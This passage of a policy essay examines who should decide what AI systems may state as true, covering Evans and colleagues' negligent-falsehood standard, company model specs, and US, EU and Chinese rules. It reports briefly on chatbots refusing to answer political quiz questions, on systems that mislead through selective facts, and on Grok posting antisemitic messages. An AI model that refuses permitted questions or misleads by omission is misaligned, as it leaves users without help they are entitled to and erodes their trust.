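The simplest proposal is to show users the evidence behind an answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the evidence tended to trust the AI less, while those who made more use of its explanations tended to trust it more. Both relationships were fairly weak, and people who already distrust an AI may be more likely to look at the evidence. Still, the contrast suggests that sources and explanations are not interchangeable. A source gives readers a chance to catch a wrong answer that a fluent explanation can make more convincing.

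Readers have to open the source, though, and they may be least likely to do so when they like the answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A supporter of a higher minimum wage might check a study that predicts job losses but accept one that predicts none. Citing good evidence on both sides would help more than adding more links that support one answer.

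A chatbot could also ask users what they think before it answers. If someone asks whether rent control works, it could first ask what they expect to happen to the supply of housing. Ghosh and colleagues describe an experiment with 94 university students in which those who used a questioning chatbot scored higher on their research projects and on reflective thinking. They also describe a system that makes users commit to a position before it shows them counterarguments. This gives people a view of their own to compare with the AI's, though it might also make them more reluctant to change their minds. The results for people who asked for hints in the fractions experiment also give the approach some tentative support. Asking questions first suits learning and difficult decisions better than simple facts, since a voter who asks for a registration deadline only needs the date.

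Ghosh and colleagues propose an interface with several AI voices, such as a sceptic, an optimist, a fact checker and a philosopher, who answer side by side. The user then has to compare the answers instead of accepting one. But the voices would typically come from the same underlying model, so they could share its errors. If all four repeat the same false statistic, the user may mistake one source for four. Models also seem to be poor at imitating real disagreement. In a study that the review cites, models' simulations of 277 professional philosophers showed much more consensus than the philosophers' actual views.

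Several voices can also pressure people to conform. The same review reports that a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions on topics such as self-driving cars more than a single agent did, and that younger and less educated people were more susceptible. The voices therefore need to really disagree where informed people do, but a sceptic who invented doubts about settled facts would create false balance. Models from different companies, or links to people who hold each view, might be more independent than four characters played by one model.

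All these designs require more effort from users, and many may not want to make it. Companies could make the questions compulsory, but withholding an answer to make people think harder is itself paternalistic. An optional setting would respect users' choices, though by Ahlstrom-Vij's argument, those who need it most may be the least likely to turn it on. Companies could instead turn it on by default for contested questions and let users skip straight to the answer. To find out whether that works, researchers would have to test people's unaided reasoning months later, because users might give higher satisfaction ratings to the version that does the thinking for them.

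## Who should decide what an AI may state as true?

The company that makes a chatbot usually decides what it may state as true. The US government sets conditions for the models it buys, European law largely does not regulate slant, and China's government defines which political answers are acceptable. Some researchers want independent bodies to judge whether AI systems tell the truth. Such a body could do a lot of good on settled facts, but on contested questions it could impose its own mistakes or politics on everyone who uses the systems.

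### A standard against negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues propose a standard against *negligent falsehoods* rather than all false statements, since a system can be wrong for good reasons. A statement is a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this, regardless of why the system made it.

This standard is stricter than the rules for people. Laws against lying often require proof of harm, an intention to deceive, or both. It is unclear whether an AI system has intentions, and tracing harm takes a lot of work. Evans and colleagues also think a strict standard would be less of a burden for AI than for people, because developers can record what a system says and automate some of the checking, and because it wouldn't restrict anyone's own freedom to speak.

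In one version of the proposal, evaluators give each statement an accuracy score from 0 to 1, using everything known by the time of the review. A benchmark group of AI systems, with only the information available when the statement was made, scores it too. The statement is negligent if

evaluators' score < *t* and benchmark score < *t*

where *t* is a threshold that can rise as AI improves. Suppose *t* is 0.3, and in early 2020 a chatbot told users that COVID-19 does not spread through the air. Evaluators looking back might give that 0.05, but benchmark systems limited to what doctors knew then might give it 0.6. The statement was false but not negligent. A chatbot that repeated it today would fail on both scores. A company could not escape by releasing a weak model, because the benchmark does not depend on the model that made the statement.

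Evans and colleagues use the minimum wage as an example of a question that evaluators could not settle. They would penalise a system for stating flatly that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but not if it added that many people read the evidence differently. A system could even suggest that the Earth is flat, as long as it made clear that almost every scientist disagrees. Readers might tire of so many caveats, and Evans and colleagues expect this to push developers towards systems that use them sparingly.

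### Certifiers and adjudicators

The proposal needs two kinds of institution. A *certifier* tests a system before its release, and an *adjudicator* rules on statements that people dispute afterwards. A certifier can't foresee every conversation, and it has to make sure that the released system is the one it tested. An adjudicator works with real conversations but may never see an error that no user noticed.

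A certifier needs a large sample to detect rare errors. If a system states a negligent falsehood in one of every 1,000 conversations, a certifier that examined 1,000 conversations would have a 37% chance of finding none. It would need to examine about 3,000 to cut that chance to 5%.

When false statements are rare, even an accurate adjudicator can flag more true statements than false ones. Suppose software checks 10,000 statements, of which 100 are false, and judges 98% of both true and false statements correctly. It will flag 98 false statements and 198 true ones, so two-thirds of the flagged statements will be true. Evans and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to more thorough reviews, such as expert panels or juries of ordinary people. In this example, if a second reviewer checked the flagged statements with the same accuracy but made independent mistakes, about 96 false statements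 and four true ones would stay flagged. If the reviewer relied on the same reference works as the software, many more of the true statements would stay flagged.

Companies could seek certification voluntarily and display it to attract customers, or an app store or government could require it. A requirement that covered more AI systems would give people more reason to trust AI systems in general, but mistakes in certification would also affect more people.

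### Capture and ossification

Evans and colleagues compare the worst version of their proposal to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. One of the two main dangers they name is *capture*, in which a political party or another interest gains control of the evaluators and uses them for propaganda or censorship. A captured certifier could insist on what they call "brainwashed" systems, and a captured adjudicator could suppress individual claims. The temptation to capture evaluators is greatest on politically important questions, many of which also have ambiguous evidence.

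*Ossification* can happen without bad faith. The evaluators make an honest mistake and later follow their own precedent. Developers train models to satisfy them, the evaluators may use those models to help with new rulings, and people hear the alternative less and less. In mid-2020, a public health agency that wanted its AI to say that COVID-19 is airborne would have struggled to verify the claim. Under a strict standard, the agency might have left the claim out, even though it was right.

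To reduce these dangers, Evans and colleagues would let AI systems express almost any view with suitable caveats, including a warning that the official evaluators would probably call it false. They see a ban on expressing some opinions, even with caveats, as a sign that a standard is going wrong. They also argue that evaluators should base rulings on evidence rather than precedent and reopen them when new evidence appears, and that the rules should not extend to human speech.

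Caveats protect better against official positions becoming fixed than against capture of the body that sets them. A captured body could require warnings only on claims that one party dislikes. Even if "many experts disagree" were accurate every time it appeared, readers would come to think that only the other party's claims were disputed.

Evans and colleagues also consider having several evaluation bodies, or decentralised ones modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets. Having several bodies makes it harder to capture all of them but easier to capture at least one. If each of three bodies has an independent 10% chance of being captured, there is a 0.1% chance that all three are captured and a 27% chance that at least one is. The harm a captured body can do depends on how the bodies' decisions are combined. If a model needs approval from all three, one captured body can block it. If any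 one approval is enough, a captured body can approve its allies' falsehoods but can't block a model that another body approves.

### Misleading people without a false statement

Critics of the proposal argue that a narrow standard could do harm even if its evaluators were honest and accurate. A system that gains from misleading people but may not state falsehoods can still mislead them by selecting facts, telling stories or hinting. One critic compares this to barring a very strong chess program from checkmating with its queen, since it would still win as often in other ways. A certificate of truthfulness would also encourage people to trust the system more.

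Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which six mislead through falsehoods and four through selective use of facts. Readers believe half of what it tells them, so it misleads them five times on average. A certification standard then eliminates the falsehoods, but seven answers now mislead through selective use of facts, and readers who have seen the certificate believe 80% of what they read. The chatbot gives fewer misleading answers than before, but it misleads readers more often, an average of 5.6 times.

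Costello and colleagues ran an experiment in which GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories. The results only partly support the critics, because instructing the model to be accurate more than halved the rise in belief but didn't eliminate it. The participants were not given a certificate, so the experiment doesn't show how extra trust would affect their beliefs.

Caveats can also mislead. If a usually well-informed chatbot says it has no idea whether a vaccine is safe, then adds that the consensus is that it is safe, readers may reasonably suspect that something is wrong with the consensus.

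Evans and colleagues propose a partial answer called *truthfulness amplification*. A user who suspects that a chatbot's account of the minimum wage is one-sided could ask it whether a day of independent research would change their mind. Even if the account contained no falsehoods, a false "no" would violate the truthfulness standard. The method works only if users are suspicious enough to ask, and a chatbot that could predict which users would never ask could mislead them. Certifiers could protect these users by asking such questions during testing.

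### What companies tell their models

Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave in a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version says Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true and should not tell even white lies. Anthropic calls this being truthful, but in Evans and colleagues' terms it is a rule of honesty, because a sincere mistake would not break it. On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and not volunteer opinions, and it may decline to share a view when asked. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if the answer is unwelcome. Businesses building products on Claude can change some of these defaults, for example by having it give one-sided arguments for debating practice.

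OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has since early 2025 instructed models not to steer users towards an agenda or mislead them by leaving out important context. This is stricter than the standard Evans and colleagues propose, because it rules out the one-sided account of wages. Under the Spec, models should describe the significant views on disputed topics fairly, particularly those with reliable support. OpenAI's bias test penalises models both for expressing personal political opinions and for refusing needlessly.

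xAI publishes many of the standing instructions it gives Grok. In July 2025, they told Grok to assume that viewpoints in the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. xAI removed the second instruction within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. Researchers could trace the tilt in Grok's explanations of abortion posts to a single guideline only because xAI had published its instructions.

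Anthropic and OpenAI try to separate contested questions from settled ones, whereas xAI's instructions are based on distrust of conventional sources. But a company's written rules don't reliably predict how a particular version of its model will behave. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a 2025 test of seven chatbots on two political quizzes. Gemini consistently refused to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered and added context, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, refused far more often. Most of the others answered after one or two reminders to pick an option.

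An owner can also overrule any general policy. In July 2025, Grok told a user that misinformation and disinformation were the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called this an "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version named low birth rates instead, according to Brookings. One person had changed the answer to a highly contested question for every Grok user. Musk's control was incomplete, though. Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass Test, but it still came out as an "establishment liberal" on the Pew Research Center's quiz.

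### US rules for federal purchases

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* means that it does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

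The order responds to some real failures, such as one company's image generator changing the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Its truth-seeking principle resembles what researchers on calibration recommend. Its neutrality principle is harder to defend as neutral, because the order names only one side's ideas as dogma. The order includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" in its description of DEI. How much unconscious bias affects hiring is partly a question for research. If a company's model reported that research, the company could not be sure whether an official would call the answer truthful or ideological.

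This is close to the capture that Evans and colleagues feared. Within days of the order, the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute in New York, warned that it would promote censorship and make AI less reliable, because companies would have to match each agency's definition of truth-seeking and neutrality. In its defence, the order covers only what the government buys, and states that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. But if selling everyone the same model is cheaper for companies, a condition of federal contracts could still change the answers the public gets.

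The principle also seems to address the less common cause of slant. It forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments, but much of the slant researchers have measured may come from training text and ratings that nobody chose for their politics.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, told agencies in December 2025 how to apply the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask each vendor for at least four things:

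- its policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data
- guidance for users
- a way to report answers that break the principles

Agencies may also ask for the model's standing instructions, the results of tests with paired political prompts, and details of any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and the order requires the vendor to pay for removing the system. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

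Neither text contains a test of truthfulness or names a body to carry one out. Each agency decides, mostly from the vendor's own documents. Hickok (2026) criticises this reliance in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*. OMB set no minimum level of detail for these documents, and it asked agencies to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". xAI had signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply Grok for $0.42 per agency. Civil society groups, including Hickok's own, had complained that Grok broke the order by producing conspiracy theories and casting doubt on the Holocaust's death toll. Hickok wrote that, as of March 2026, the administration had taken no action against a vendor and was expanding its use of Grok.

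Hickok also objects that complaints about bad answers go to the vendor, which has a conflict of interest. This is a fair criticism of the vendor's channel, but OMB separately requires agencies to give their own staff a way to report such answers. Members of the public who get a false answer from a government chatbot have no equivalent guarantee.

The rules became more concrete in late 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, had drafted a standard AI clause for contracts. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of it, including the "unbiased AI principles". Around the start of October, GSA issued a version for new contracts without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued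 an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). This version included some changes that industry groups had requested and was due to take effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some commenters on the draft were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The Pentagon then issued its own guidance to procurement officials, as Harper (2026) reported on 23 October in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

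### Why slant is mostly legal in Europe

Tsirtsis and colleagues examined whether the European Union's AI Act or Digital Services Act would stop a company from offering an AI tool that slants users' posts. They concluded that the practice is problematic but legal.

Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested their models, but it is unclear whether they must test for political bias. Developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a biased edit would count as one. The act's strict rules for "high-risk" systems apply to AI intended to influence elections or voting, and a tool for polishing posts is not intended for that. Companies that publish AI-written text to inform the public must label it, unless a person has reviewed it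 and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must identify and reduce systemic risks, undergo independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data. The listed risks include harm to civic discourse and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues think judges might not count biased edits among these risks, partly because such edits need not be false.

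Their reading of the AI Act is convincing. The Digital Services Act seems to leave more room, because a true but slanted text can also harm civic discourse. As they acknowledge, evidence that biased edits have this effect on real people is missing. They also doubt that the EU would enforce its rules firmly against large American companies, although it fined X €120 million in 2025 for breaking the Digital Services Act.

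### A legal duty to tell the truth

Three of the same researchers had earlier proposed a more direct remedy. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell describe a harm they call *careless speech*, in which a model gives confident, plausible answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Each error may be too small to notice or to sue over, but together they can degrade what a society knows. The researchers found that European law imposes only limited duties to tell the truth, mostly in particular sectors. They propose a general duty to tell the truth for companies that provide models, drawing on the duties of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, and want these companies to use open, democratic processes to bring models closer to the truth.

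A legal duty on the provider suits an AI's factual errors better than defamation law, which requires a victim whose reputation has suffered. If a chatbot gives a million people a wrong unemployment figure, probably none of them can show a loss worth taking to court. The duty could require reasonable care, such as testing, citing sources and correcting known errors, without a ruling on every sentence.

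But a court would still have to decide when a company had been careless, and on contested questions that means deciding how much confidence the evidence justifies. Open processes would make those decisions more legitimate but not more accurate, since a citizens' panel could be as wrong as a ministry about the effect of rent control. In the United States, a general duty would probably also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech.

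### China's definition of acceptable answers

China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to make their output more accurate and reliable. The same rules ban content that undermines state power or national unity, and require output to uphold "core socialist values".

A supporting technical standard turns these rules into a test. Providers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers to a sample must be acceptable. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those in a sample. To discourage evasive refusals, the standard also requires a bank of at least 500 questions on subjects such as China's political system and history, of which the model may refuse no more than 5%.

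The method looks much like the certification that Evans and colleagues describe, with a test before release, a bank of questions and a pass mark. But the state defines the acceptable answers, and adding caveats to a forbidden view doesn't make it acceptable. The rules may also affect users abroad, since Chinese companies make many of the best openly available models. They may be one reason Qwen wrote favourably about China's political system in the test by Röttger and colleagues, though its training text could also explain that.

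### Standards, competition, disclosure and audits

Central standards work best where an official record exists and a mistake does serious harm. Arizona law, for example, sets the deadline for registering to vote, and supporters of every party have the same interest in getting it right. A rule that chatbots must give the correct date or refer voters to the election office would require no philosophical or political judgment. But someone still has to decide which questions such rules should cover. A government could protect a false claim merely by declaring the question unsettled and requiring models to present both sides.

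Competition between models avoids giving any one body the power to decide what AI may state as true. If ten companies make independent judgements, a mistake by one reaches only its own users, and a rival can gain customers by correcting it. But Evans and colleagues doubt that the market would supply enough truthfulness, because customers can't pay to avoid errors they don't notice, and much of the benefit of a truthful system goes to people who never bought it. They compare the problem to corruption, which persists in many countries even though most customers would rather deal with honest companies.

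Competition also does not guarantee a real choice of views. Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's social network Truth Social, cited only a few outlets, all conservative, yet scored on the liberal side of both quizzes in the Brookings test. Its developers had apparently changed its sources but little else. Gab's Arya gave conservative answers, but when the researchers asked each question three times, its answers varied on 42.5% of the questions.

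Disclosure is less demanding, because a company can publish its instructions and test results without anyone ruling on what is true. It works well when a slant comes from an instruction, as it did in Grok's explanations of posts, but badly when the slant comes from training, because the company may not know about it. Even an honest document may not help much, since a reader who learns that a model should "describe the significant views fairly" still doesn't know which views the model will treat as significant.

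Independent audits can find slants that companies have missed or would prefer not to disclose. Hickok argues that the government should not leave testing to the companies that profit from the results, and Brookings calls for a shared measure of political bias that outsiders can apply. OpenAI has not released enough detail for others to repeat its bias test. Anthropic has published its test, so outsiders can check the work, but they would still be using Anthropic's definition of even-handedness.

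Companies would train their models to score well on a single shared measure, so any political assumption in it would spread to all the models. That would be less likely if several auditors with different politics assessed the same published chatbot answers. If a conservative and a progressive auditor both found that a chatbot left out the best argument against a higher minimum wage, the company would have a strong reason to correct the omission. If the auditors disagreed, readers could compare the published answers for themselves.

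Auditors of this kind do not need the power to block a model, which makes them a less attractive target for capture than a certifier, but they also have less influence over a company that ignores them. Government agencies could supply some of that influence by requiring vendors, as a condition of their contracts, to submit to outside tests and publish the results. The agencies would not have to decide what counts as neutral. OMB already lets agencies ask for the results of a vendor's own bias tests, so the main change would be who runs the tests.
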